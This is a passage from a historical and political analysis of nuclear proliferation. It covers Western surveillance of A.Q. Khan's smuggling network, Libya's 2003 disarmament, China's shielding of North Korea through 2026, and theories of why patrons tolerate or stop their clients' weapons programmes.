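By the spring of 2000, American and British intelligence agencies knew that Khan was running an international smuggling business and suspected that Libya was a customer. They let the business run until October 2003, when they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to an Italian port.

Critics say the delay began much earlier. Leonard Weiss, a former nonproliferation aide to Senator John Glenn, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* that American intelligence had tracked Khan for more than two decades while officials made little attempt to break up his network. But Laufer thinks Western agencies "completely missed" Khan's shift from buyer to seller. Both can be right, because an agency could follow Khan's purchases closely and still know nothing about his sales.

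### Dutch suspicions and American requests

Frits Veerman, the photographer who had worked with Khan at FDO, warned the Dutch security service, the BVD, that Khan was a spy. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch Socialist Party (SP), reports that the BVD already knew about Khan and that the CIA had asked it not to intervene.

That claim comes from Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister. In August 2005 he told the radio programme Argos that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone in 1975 and again in 1986, so that it could follow him and learn more. Rediff (2005) reported him saying that in 1975 the BVD also asked his ministry not to act. A State Department spokesman declined to discuss "events long in the past", according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

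Other accounts describe two requests but date them differently. Laufer puts them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites a New York Times report that put one in the late 1970s and the other in the 1980s. The dates matter because Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975. A request made before then would have protected him while he was still collecting centrifuge plans, whereas a later one could only have protected him on return visits. He made several, at least one with the approval of the BVD's chief.

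If the CIA did let Khan leave in order to follow him, it learned little at first. American analysts kept expecting a plutonium bomb and did not discover Pakistan's centrifuge plant until 1978. Either the surveillance failed or Lubbers, speaking thirty years later, dated the first request too early. Khan's freedom was useful to Pakistan. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, even the mild 1980 report to the Dutch parliament accepted that Pakistan had plausibly gained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time.

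None of this is evidence that the CIA knew about exports. Michael Maloof, a former Pentagon official, argued in The Washington Times (2006) that the request to the Dutch suggested the agency may have known of Khan's help to Iran and North Korea. But Khan had nothing to sell in 1975, and his associates made their first deal with Iran in 1987, a year after the later request that Lubbers described.

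### Warnings about the sales, 1989 to 1999

The earliest known warning that Khan was selling dates from 1989, when the CIA learned that he was giving Iran centrifuge designs and parts, according to two former American officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). Robert Einhorn read about this when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991. He and his colleagues knew that Khan travelled a lot but thought he was mostly buying. They also thought the Iranian connection had lapsed and that Iran was turning to Russia, but Iran made its second deal with the network in 1993–94.

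In the mid-1990s, IAEA inspectors found a record of Khan's offer to Iraq. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the United States and its allies failed to act on that hint as well.

By late 1998 American intelligence had evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, raised the matter over lunch in Islamabad in January 1999. He did not name Khan, but another American at the lunch told the Los Angeles Times that his meaning was clear. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif replied that Pakistan's dealings with North Korea involved only conventional equipment. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier and no relation to the scientist, called the American warnings "very vague" and said that Pakistan would have acted on real evidence. His claim is convenient for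 Pakistan, but nobody could test it because American officials did not share their best evidence until 2003.

Ignorance therefore explains the first sales to Iran fairly well. It explains the 1990s less well, because officials then had reports of exports and gave them too little weight. Some of that was honest misjudgement, which is closer to ignorance than to tolerance. But Albright and Hinderstein also think the United States too often put other priorities ahead of exposing Khan.

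### Inside the network

American intelligence officers found it very hard to get close to Khan in Pakistan. Once he moved production for Libya to workshops abroad, they could watch his business more easily, probably by intercepting calls and e-mails. George Tenet, the former CIA director, later told an audience, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

*Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission on intelligence, states that by 2000 the agencies had information about centrifuge shipments bound for Libya. By September 2000 they knew the network was mass-producing parts. In March 2002 a British assessment described the network's base in Dubai and its production in Malaysia, and a few months later the agencies concluded that the network was central to Libya's weapons programme.

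They also thought the danger was growing. In 2001 American analysts moved the earliest date for a Libyan nuclear weapon from 2015 to 2007. They were wrong because they assumed that if Libya could buy the parts, it could make them work. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the Iraq War, Iran, North Korea and Libya were "probably of greater concern than Iraq" in 2001 as nuclear and missile proliferators.

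### Why they waited

Einhorn said that the United States could have stopped the parts of the network it knew about "at any time". Officials debated whether to act or to keep watching until they understood the network better, and "the case for waiting prevailed". Tenet defended that choice by arguing that if the agencies struck too early, they would remove only the most visible members, and the rest could rebuild the network (quoted in Tobey 2017, *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*).

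The intelligence agencies had their own reason to wait. One former intelligence officer said that acting on intercepted information could have exposed a crucial source or a collection system worth millions of dollars. Richard Falkenrath, who worked on the National Security Council staff in 2001, recalled a suspicion that the agencies were "all about reporting and watching". He also recalled officials asking what Pakistan would tolerate.

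That question became much more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban and American officials were reluctant to risk losing it. But that reluctance cannot explain the wait from April 2000 to September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan less and had little aid left to withdraw. After the attacks, the United States lifted its nonproliferation sanctions and began a large aid programme, which restored its leverage at a time when it was least willing to use it.

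Secrecy also kept intelligence from officials who might have acted on it. Tenet often briefed only the president on Khan. In the spring of 2003 the State Department sanctioned Khan's former laboratory for missile deals but said it had too little evidence to impose sanctions for nuclear ones, according to Laufer. By then the intelligence agencies had been watching the nuclear business for three years. The officials who made the decision may not have seen the intelligence, or they may have wanted to protect its sources or spare Pakistan.

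The wish to learn more by watching best explains the first year and a half. After September 2001, the wish to keep watching and the need for Pakistan were both reasons to delay, and it is difficult to tell from public evidence which mattered more.

### What the network delivered meanwhile

The dates below come mostly from Laufer. The last column separates goods that Libya gave up from those that other customers kept.

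| Date | Delivery | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Centrifuge parts for Iran | Iran kept them |
| Late 1990s to 2001 or later | Centrifuges and drawings for North Korea | North Korea kept them |
| September 2000 | Two P-2 centrifuges for Libya | Libya gave up its centrifuge equipment |
| 2001 | 1.87 tons of uranium hexafluoride for Libya | Removed by air in January 2004 |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Plans for a nuclear weapon for Libya | Removed by air in January 2004; copies may survive |
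| December 2002 to August 2003 | Four shipments of aluminium parts from Malaysia to Dubai, bound for Libya | Western officials seized parts for 1,000 centrifuges |

The weapon plans were the most serious item Libya received during the period of close surveillance. The Los Angeles Times calculated that they arrived at least 18 months after American and British agencies had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring and had identified Libya as a suspected customer. It is unclear whether the agencies knew about the plans at the time. John Wolf, who was then the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, was unsure whether they had found out before Libya decided to disarm. *Case Study* says the agencies discovered that the network was Libya's source for a weapon design, but does not give a date.

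Tahir, Khan's chief organiser abroad, signed the contract for the Malaysian parts in December 2001, about twenty months after the agencies had linked Khan to Libya. Earlier action might have prevented those parts from being made.

Still, Libya's surrender of about 500 tons of equipment reversed most of the physical harm done by waiting after 2000. The earlier failures did more harm. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. Iran's 500 P-1 machines could have produced only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, but the designs allowed Iran to build more machines. If American officials had acted on the 1989 report, they might have prevented Iran's second deal, but by 2000 it was too late to do so.

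Waiting also gave the network time to destroy evidence. In the summer of 2002, more than a year before the seizure, its members realised that somebody was watching them and began shredding papers and deleting e-mails. The deliveries to Libya make it hard to accept Tobey's claim that the CIA watched Khan so closely that he could pose little danger.

### The *BBC China* and Libya's decision

Defenders of the wait reply that it disarmed Libya. Wolf called the Khan case a "textbook case of government doing things right".

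In March 2003, as the Iraq War began, Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, approached British intelligence about the country's weapons. Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, and a British colleague met the Libyans several times over the next six months. In September Gaddafi himself told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file". He would consider "visits" by experts but objected to inspections.

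British intelligence had meanwhile received a tip about a shipment from the Malaysian factory. In early October, with German and Italian consent, the German-owned ship *BBC China* was brought into the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts labelled "used machine parts". On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure, and they agreed to admit a team of American and British experts, which arrived on 19 October.

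Even then the Libyans concealed much of the nuclear programme. Kappes and his colleague confronted them with more evidence in November, and during a second visit in December the Libyans admitted having the weapon plans. After negotiations in London and a call from Prime Minister Tony Blair to Gaddafi, Libya publicly renounced its weapons on 19 December.

This sequence is good evidence that detailed intelligence helped. The first expert visit came little more than two weeks after the seizure, following six months of talks that had not produced one. *Case Study* calls the seizure a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes.

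But it was not the only factor. Gaddafi's government had made its approach seven months earlier, and Kappes thought it wanted foreign investment and an end to its isolation. *Case Study* suggests that Libya's slow technical progress may also have influenced Gaddafi. An earlier seizure might have worked too, since the CIA and its British counterpart had been secretly meeting Libyan officials for years to discuss terrorism, but nobody can know whether Gaddafi would have given way before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

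The claim that patience exposed the whole network is weaker. The Americans and their allies missed a container of centrifuge parts from Turkey that was also aboard the *BBC China*. It reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it. Collins and Frantz, in *Fallout*, consider the 2003 action too little and too late. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't see what was gained by waiting." His objection is fair for Iran and North Korea, neither of which disarmed, but too harsh for Libya, because the intelligence gathered during the wait helped to break down Libya's denials.

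### Confession, pardon and a closed case

President George W. Bush met Musharraf in New York on 24 September 2003 and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. According to Tobey, the Americans expected Pakistanis to care more about treason than proliferation, so Tenet told Musharraf that Khan was "betraying your country" and showed him drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Musharraf replied, "Thank you George, I will take care of this." Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, brought more evidence on 6 October.

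Musharraf still took four months to act publicly. Secretary of State Colin Powell recalled calling him in early 2004 to warn that the United States would publish its evidence within weeks. Khan confessed on television on 4 February, and Musharraf pardoned him.

Pakistan then kept Khan away from foreign investigators. They could submit written questions through the Pakistani government, which passed back the replies. At the House hearing *The A.Q. Khan Network: Case Closed?* (2006), Representative Gary Ackerman complained that American officials could not be sure the answers came from Khan. Pakistan had detained about a dozen people and prosecuted none. It released the last of them, Mohammad Farooq (not the Dubai trader with a similar name), in the spring of 2006. He had managed the laboratory's foreign purchasing. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) records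 that a foreign ministry spokesperson declared the chapter "closed" on 2 May.

Several other countries opened investigations, but many prosecutions started slowly. Albright told the House hearing that for more than a year the United States had ignored Swiss requests for help with the case against Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. He called the Tinners key members of the network and said he found the American silence difficult to understand.

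The American government did not punish Pakistan for its refusal. Congress approved $3 billion in economic and military aid over five years, and Bush named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that eases military cooperation. Ackerman had proposed withholding military equipment until the United States had complete information about the network, but a House committee defeated his amendment. Edward Royce, who chaired the hearing, wanted more pressure but warned against destabilising Pakistan, because radical Islamists might seize its nuclear arsenal.

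In January 2009 the State Department imposed sanctions on 13 people, including Khan, and three companies. In *Cable 09STATE2508* (2009), the department told American embassies to emphasise that no government was on the list. Later that year Pakistan was still refusing access to Khan, according to the Arms Control Association, although the restrictions on him had ended and American officials considered him a "serious proliferation risk". The department lifted its sanctions on Tahir in 2019.

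American policy after the seizure therefore came close to protecting Pakistan. The United States insisted that the sales stop and helped stop them, but it limited the pressure on Pakistan to explain them.

### China and the papers from Libya

In February 2004 the Washington Post reported that the weapons documents from Libya included Chinese text. John Bolton, an American undersecretary of state, was in Beijing when the report appeared. He spoke of "very good discussions" about stopping weapons shipments, according to Dawn's *US urges China to help contain spread of WMDs* (2004).

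The next day Zhang Qiyue, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said China was "seriously concerned" and was seeking more information. She neither confirmed nor denied the report. *China concerned over proliferation* (Joseph, 2004) contrasts her reply with the flat denials Chinese officials used to give. In April the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Fact Sheet* (2004) nevertheless repeated that China's policy was not to help other countries develop nuclear weapons.

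China had good reason to avoid a quarrel. A press review by the Swiss Embassy in Beijing (2004) noted that China had applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group and was in talks about the Missile Technology Control Regime. It joined the suppliers' group that May, three months after the story about the Libyan papers. American officials could also treat the matter as past, since they believed that China's early help with Pakistan's bomb had ended in the 1980s.

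Mishra writes that Chinese officials urged Musharraf to end the controversy because they feared Khan would describe his dealings with them. The claim needs caution because Mishra worked for an Indian defence institute and does not name the officials. The motive is plausible, though, because Khan's account of the Chinese uranium was not yet public.

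## Objecting while protecting: China and North Korea

China's relationship with North Korea is the clearest modern case of a patron protecting a client whose bomb it opposes. China has said for more than thirty years that it wants a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons. North Korea has tested six since 2006, and for most of that time China has been its largest trading partner and main source of oil.

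A protecting patron wants its client to disarm but also to survive, and these aims can conflict. Suppose North Korea's rulers would give up their weapons only after losing 60 percent of their foreign trade, while China's leaders think a loss of 40 percent would bring the government down. China will then keep the loss below 40 percent, which is too little to make the rulers disarm. But if they would give way at 30 percent, a loss between 30 and 40 percent could work, and China would be choosing not to apply enough pressure if it stopped at 10. The real figures are unknown, and much of the dispute over China's conduct is about whether any level of pressure could have made North Korea disarm without bringing down its government.

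### What China could have known

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which they believed used Pakistani technology. North Korea later denied making the admission. That month China's president, Jiang Zemin, met President Bush in Texas and claimed to be "completely in the dark" about North Korea's nuclear weapons, according to Kan. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because North Korea's plutonium programme had caused an international crisis eight years earlier. He could more plausibly have been unaware of the enrichment programme, although there were clues that it existed.

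IISS's *Pakistan and North Korea* (2002) reports that cargo flights between the two countries rose from about three a month in autumn 1997 to roughly nine in January 1998. A direct flight from Islamabad to Pyongyang covers about 4,700 kilometres, nearly all of it over China. Avoiding China would have meant flying round India and South-East Asia, so Chinese air traffic controllers almost certainly handled these flights.

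The evidence that the planes refuelled in China is weaker. Pakistan sent a C-130 transport plane to North Korea in July 2002, and a heavily loaded C-130 could not normally fly that far without a stop. Kan suggests that Pakistani planes may have used Chinese military airfields, but the only official confirmation of refuelling concerns North Korean planes. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, told the Senate in September 2003 that his department had complained to China about North Korean planes crossing its airspace or refuelling there. A Japanese newspaper, cited by Space Daily, reported that a Pakistani-flagged ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles had refuelled at a Chinese port that March, relying mainly on an unnamed American official. Pakistan acknowledges the C-130 flight but says the plane collected shoulder-fired missiles and carried no nuclear technology, according to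 Rediff's *Pak denies its plane delivered nuclear equipment to N Korea* (2004). None of these reports places a Pakistani plane with centrifuges aboard at a Chinese airfield.

China could have approved every flight without knowing what was in the crates, since the missile trade offered an obvious explanation for the traffic. But Chinese officials had a better idea than most of what Khan could sell, because he had supplied their own centrifuge programme. In 1999, according to Squassoni's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006), they also questioned a North Korean defector who claimed that his country was running a secret uranium processing site under a mountain. "Processing" may have meant something less advanced than enrichment. The defector later went back to North Korea, where he was presumably killed.

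China therefore had grounds for suspicion by 1999, though probably not good evidence. American intelligence agencies, which were looking much harder, said in November 2002 that they had only recently found clear evidence of a centrifuge plant. China's inaction before 2002 looks more like a failure to ask questions than tolerance, but after October 2002 China could no longer claim not to know.

### Oil and talks

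North Korea gets most of its crude oil through a pipeline from the Chinese border city of Dandong. In early 2003, according to press reports, the flow stopped for about three days after a North Korean missile test. Chinese officials blamed a technical problem. In April, North Korean diplomats met American and Chinese officials in Beijing, and in August China hosted the first round of the six-party talks, which also included South Korea, Japan and Russia.

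If China cut off the oil deliberately, this was its boldest known use of leverage over North Korea, and one it could deny. North Korea came to Beijing for talks afterwards, which suggests that the cutoff worked, but it had other reasons to come. American forces had just invaded Iraq, and Chinese envoys had been pressing North Korea to accept a meeting. At most, the episode shows that China could get North Korean officials to attend talks.

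Chinese troop movements that year were just as ambiguous. In September 2003 the army replaced the paramilitary police on the North Korean border, apparently as a warning. According to Kan, the Pentagon told Congress in 2004 that China had "avoided taking real steps to pressure North Korea" and that the troops also improved China's ability to stop refugees or respond to a North Korean collapse.

The six-party talks had some success. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The agreement stalled, partly because American action against a Macau bank led to a freeze on about $25 million of North Korean money, and North Korea tested its first bomb a year later. A further deal in 2007 shut down its plutonium reactor, but in April 2009 North Korea left the talks for good. The talks had stopped plutonium production for a while, and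 they allowed China to present itself as part of the solution without choosing between its client and the United States.

### From anger to accommodation

China reacted most sharply to North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006. That April, China's defence minister, Cao Gangchuan, had raised the nuclear programme during a visit to Pyongyang, and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, did not receive him. Chinese customs recorded no crude oil exports to North Korea in September, though the reason is unclear. The day after the test, China's foreign ministry said the test would have a "negative impact" on relations and denied that North Korea was an ally, even though the two countries had a mutual assistance treaty dating from 1961.

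After the second test, in May 2009, the anger passed much faster. Cao's successor, Liang Guanglie, spent five days in North Korea that November. He met Kim and recalled that the two countries' friendship had been "sealed in blood" in the Korean War. According to Kan, he did not mention the nuclear programme. In 2010, after investigators found that North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, the Chinese military opposed American and South Korean naval exercises in the Yellow Sea. The following year China gave or sold North Korea 3,000 to 4,000 military trucks and jeeps.

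One shipment came closer to assistance. In August 2011 a Chinese company sent North Korea four heavy vehicles, listed in the shipping papers as "off-road trucks". The manufacturer belonged to a state-owned missile company. The following April, North Korea paraded what appeared to be a long-range missile on a 16-wheel launcher of the same type. Chinese officials said they had followed UN rules. An unnamed White House official blamed "poor performance" in enforcing sanctions, not "willful proliferation", and suggested that a North Korean front company could have bought the vehicles for civilian use. That is possible, since the shipment apparently did not include the launching equipment. Still, border officials had good reason to question the export of four 122-ton trucks to North Korea.

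The third test, in February 2013, brought some financial pressure. In May the state-owned Bank of China closed the account of North Korea's main foreign exchange bank. But that August, as China's defence minister visited Washington, a senior Chinese officer told reporters that the United States should be more "flexible" and argued against sanctions.

At the United Nations, China voted for every round of sanctions from 2006 to 2017, often after weakening the text, and in 2011 it blocked an expert report on missile trade between Iran and North Korea that passed through China. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and two years later Russia played a key role in ending the expert panel's mandate, according to Brookings' *Is China committed to North Korean denuclearization?*

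### The trade record

Chinese customs figures show that North Korea's early tests did little to reduce its trade with China. The table gives total trade in billions of dollars, rounded.

| Tests | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1.6 (2005) | 2.0 (2007) |
| May 2009 | 2.8 (2008) | 3.5 (2010) |
| February 2013 | 6.0 (2012) | 6.4 (2014) |
| Two in 2016, one in September 2017 | 5.5 (2015) | 2.4 (2018) |

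In *The (Non) Impact of UN Sanctions on North Korea* (2008), Marcus Noland, an economist at the Peterson Institute, used charts and statistical models to look for a break in North Korea's trade with China and South Korea, its two largest partners, after the first test. He found no perceptible effect from either the test or the sanctions. He suggested that North Korea's leaders may have correctly expected a mild punishment, or may have valued the bomb so highly that they would have accepted a severe one. The trade figures fit both explanations because they don't measure how much punishment North Korea would have accepted.

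Trade totals are also a poor guide to China's intentions. Much of the growth after 2009 came from Chinese demand for North Korean coal, and trade fell in 2015 largely because coal had become cheaper. Changes in coal prices and demand can therefore lower total trade as a sanction would, or raise it enough to hide real restrictions on particular goods.

The most serious gap in the customs data is oil. China stopped publishing figures for its crude exports to North Korea after 2013, and outsiders generally estimate them at about half a million tons a year. The data also leave out smuggling, transfers between ships at sea and the wages of North Koreans working in China. They do not separate harmless goods from dangerous ones, so the four missile carriers would appear only as a small sale of vehicles.

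### Why China held back

Chinese officials and scholars have most often cited the danger that the North Korean state would collapse, sending refugees across a long land border and leaving control of its weapons uncertain. In February 2010 Wang Jisi, a professor at Peking University who followed government policy closely, warned that China would not accept a collapse or stand by while other countries took control in the North.

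North Korea is also what the Chinese army has called a buffer, keeping American and South Korean forces away from China's border. China's response to an American missile defence system in South Korea suggests how much this mattered. South Korea agreed in 2016 to host the system as protection against North Korean missiles. China objected that the system's radar might cover Chinese territory, and it retaliated against South Korea, a large trading partner, by restricting group tours and putting pressure on the company that had provided the site. At the time, China's trade with North Korea was still over $5 billion a year.

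Another reason was that Chinese officials doubted pressure would work. They had some grounds for this, since North Korea tested both a missile and a bomb within six months of Cao's visit in 2006. If China had pressed harder, it might have lost what influence it had and gained nothing.

Kan adds that China weighed what it might gain from the United States, including limits on American arms sales to Taiwan. American officials had a reason to keep relations friendly as long as they needed Chinese help with North Korea. This would explain why China wanted to be seen helping, but not why it would want the problem to continue, since North Korea's tests also gave the United States and Japan reasons to build up their forces nearby.

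China's fear of a North Korean collapse best explains its policy. It explains why China kept supplying oil, which North Korea would find hardest to replace, and why it put only limited pressure on trade and banking. The fear also gave North Korea some leverage over China, because the patron of a weak client knows, without being told, that pushing too hard may bring down the state.

### The hard case of 2017

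In 2017 China did much of what its critics had demanded. In February it suspended imports of North Korean coal for the rest of the year. After North Korea launched more missiles and conducted its sixth nuclear test, China stopped buying most of its other main exports, including iron ore, seafood and textiles. Chinese imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. This policing is difficult to reconcile with the view that China would always put its client's comfort first.

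China had several reasons to change course. Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, had never met President Xi Jinping and had executed his own uncle, who managed much of the trade with China. North Korea conducted its September 2017 test on the day Xi was hosting a summit of emerging powers. It was also close to having a missile that could reach the American mainland, and President Donald Trump was threatening war. In June the US Treasury had moved to cut a small Chinese bank off from the American financial system over its North Korean business, and larger banks risked the same treatment. Either a war on its border or sanctions on its banks would have hurt China far more than the lost trade.

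Even then, China limited its pressure on North Korea. Chinese exports to the country rose slightly in 2017, and crude oil apparently continued to flow through the pipeline. China cut what North Korea could earn much more severely than what it could buy. This reduced the money available for weapons over time without threatening the government with immediate collapse.

The results were mixed. North Korea launched its most powerful missile yet in November 2017, when the restrictions were already severe. It then declared its nuclear force complete, stopped testing and opened talks with South Korea and the United States. Kim may have changed course because of the sanctions, or because he had finished the tests he most needed. The best evidence that the sanctions hurt comes from his summit with Trump in Hanoi in February 2019. North Korean officials said afterwards that they had offered to dismantle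 the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for relief from the economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Pressure had made part of the programme negotiable, but Kim was not offering to give up his weapons.

China eased its pressure on North Korea without waiting to see whether more would achieve further results. Xi received Kim in March 2018, and UN experts soon reported growing evasion of the sanctions, some of it in Chinese waters.

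### Leverage and defiance

North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 in response to the pandemic, and its recorded trade with China fell from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to $0.3 billion in 2021, a steeper drop than any sanctions had caused. The government did not collapse, and it continued to develop missiles. This suggests that China's fear of collapse was exaggerated, but it also supports the claim that North Korea's rulers would have endured great hardship to keep their weapons.

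The comparison is imperfect because Kim chose the closure and could end it when he liked, and crude oil probably still reached the country. A long interruption of the oil supply would have affected the army and the capital more directly, but China has never tried one.

The evidence that China could have forced North Korea to disarm is therefore weak, especially after 2006. China had a better chance in 2003, when North Korea had little plutonium and had not yet tested a bomb, though nobody can be sure it would have succeeded. There is strong evidence that China could have imposed much higher costs on North Korea, because it did so in 2017. It could also have cut off oil supplies at any point. China's doubts about whether pressure would work may justify its restraint, but they don't show that it was unable to act.

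China's leverage over North Korea has probably shrunk because North Korea gained a second powerful friend when it formed a security partnership with Russia during the war in Ukraine. In September 2025, Kim told his parliament that the country would "never ever" give up its nuclear weapons (Davenport, *North Korea Rejects Talks With South Korea, Seeks Them With U.S*, 2025).

### Beijing's wording in 2025 and 2026

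Chinese accounts of the talks between Xi and Kim in 2018 and 2019 mentioned denuclearization, but the account of their September 2025 meeting in Beijing did not. That November, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a policy paper that promises to work for "peace, stability and prosperity" on the Korean Peninsula. It urges "relevant parties" to give up "aggressive deterrence and coercion", a criticism aimed mainly at the United States. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that the paper does not restate China's support for denuclearizing the peninsula.

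China has repeatedly left North Korea's denuclearisation out of its statements. One omission would prove little, and 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) notes that the American National Security Strategy, published a week after the Chinese document, did not mention North Korea at all. But after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the White House said they had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearise North Korea", while Chinese statements left the subject out, as Chen reported in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?* (2026). Xi visited Pyongyang in June, and neither government mentioned nuclear weapons afterwards. Within hours of his talks with Kim, the State Department repeated that Trump and Xi shared the goal of denuclearisation, according to The Korea Times' *US State Dep't repeats Trump, Xi's shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* (2026).

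Xi and Trump met again in Washington in September and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders promised a dialogue on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not name North Korea.

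Kim then made a state visit to China, the first by a North Korean leader in 44 years. On 1 December 2026 Xi told him that China's "firm support" for his leadership would not change and called for more trade and cross-border infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026) found no reference to the nuclear programme in either country's state media.

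South Korea's government does not think China has accepted the North as a nuclear power. *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026) quotes a senior official in the president's office, who said on 3 December that China had "never used expressions recognizing North Korea as a nuclear weapons state". He pointed out that Xi had called in November for adherence to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The official had a motive for optimism, because South Korea still wants Chinese help and opposes easing sanctions. He also admitted that China's silence could look like connivance. The 2025 Brookings commentary is more pessimistic and describes China as moving towards the position of Russia, which calls the question of denuclearization "closed".

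Brookings' *China is confronting new realities on the Korean Peninsula* describes China as now more interested in a phased freeze, with monitoring and better crisis communication, than in renewed promises of complete denuclearization. A freeze could make war less likely, but North Korea would keep its existing weapons while it lasted. China has not formally dropped its objection to those weapons, but it no longer voices that objection after meeting Kim, and it is promising him more trade. Its protection of North Korea has therefore come close to tolerance of the weapons.

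## Why patrons tolerate some clients and stop others

In the mid-1970s American officials pressed South Korea into giving up a secret nuclear weapons programme. A decade later, while Pakistani engineers were making weapons-grade uranium, American officials were certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. Both clients feared a hostile neighbour and relied on American arms, so neither fact can explain why the United States treated them differently.

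### What a patron loses when a client gets the bomb

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined why states help others get nuclear weapons. He compiled a data set of sensitive nuclear transfers to states without nuclear weapons and tested which characteristics of the suppliers best explained them. Strategic characteristics mattered most, and he found no support for the common view that states sell this technology because they need the money.

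His explanation depends on whether the supplier could invade the recipient. In a talk with the same title, Kroenig (2010) called a state powerful relative to another if it could put troops on the other's territory. Such a state loses a great deal when the other gets a bomb, because it can no longer invade or credibly threaten to. A state that could never have invaded doesn't lose that option, and it may gain if the bomb constrains a stronger rival. Kroenig therefore expects states to supply nuclear technology when they are too weak to invade the recipient, when the two share an enemy, and when the supplier does not rely for its security on a superpower that would object.

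China's help to Pakistan fits the last two conditions well, since India was a common enemy and China had no American security guarantee to lose. The first condition is harder to judge, because China had a much larger army than Pakistan and shared a border with it, but that border runs through some of the highest mountains in the world. The Soviet Union's help with China's bomb programme in the 1950s fits less well, because the two were neighbours and few countries had more to fear from a nuclear-armed China. Khan's sales to Libya look commercial, but they are evidence against the finding about money only if the Pakistani state made them.

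The theory explains assistance better than tolerance. By Kroenig's reasoning, the United States had the most to lose from each new nuclear state because it could send troops almost anywhere, so it should have tried hard to stop Pakistan.

In the 1950s, some American officials were still considering letting certain allies have nuclear weapons, but American governments came to oppose nearly all of their friends' bombs. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in a 2015 article on superpower collusion that this changed because, if the United States let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would let its own friends do the same. Each superpower would then lose influence over allies that now depended on it less, and neither would gain much advantage over the other.

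An example with invented numbers shows why this calls for collusion. Suppose a superpower gains 1 if only its own ally gets a bomb, while its rival loses 5. If both sides' allies get bombs, each superpower loses 3, and if neither side's do, nobody gains or loses. Each superpower is better off letting its ally go ahead, whatever its rival does. It gains 1 instead of nothing if the rival restrains its ally, and loses 3 instead of 5 if the rival doesn't. But if both let their allies go ahead, both lose 3. They would do better to restrain their allies together, each knowing that if it breaks the agreement, the other will too.

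In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, which also includes the rest of the world, policing takes so many resources that the superpowers can manage it only if most states give up the bomb voluntarily, leaving a few to coerce. They tested this with a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it, and found support for their predictions. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Coe adds that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation to every state, including some that it only suspected of interest. American officials also considered how the Soviet Union would react. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask the Soviets for help with nuclear weapons.

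Historians disagree about what changed American policy. Miller, who wrote with Rabinowitz on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, emphasises China's nuclear test in 1964 and India's in 1974, which made officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to another. Coe replies that Kennedy had begun tightening policy in 1961. In *Article Review Forum 68* (ed. Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which made both governments want a stable Europe. He also thinks that Soviet leaders worried far more about West Germany than about China.

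A patron can oppose a client's nuclear programme and still tolerate it. American officials opposed Pakistan's enrichment programme throughout the years when they were waiving the penalties for it. Researchers will count that as policing if their data record only the patron's opposition and not what it withheld. The superpowers' bargain cannot explain how China treated Pakistan before 1992, because China was outside the NPT until then.

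### What a client stands to lose

Many American clients evidently thought they might need their own bomb despite American protection, contrary to the usual account of American alliances. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count by Gene Gerzhoy in which 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some of them had large numbers of American troops and American nuclear weapons on their soil.

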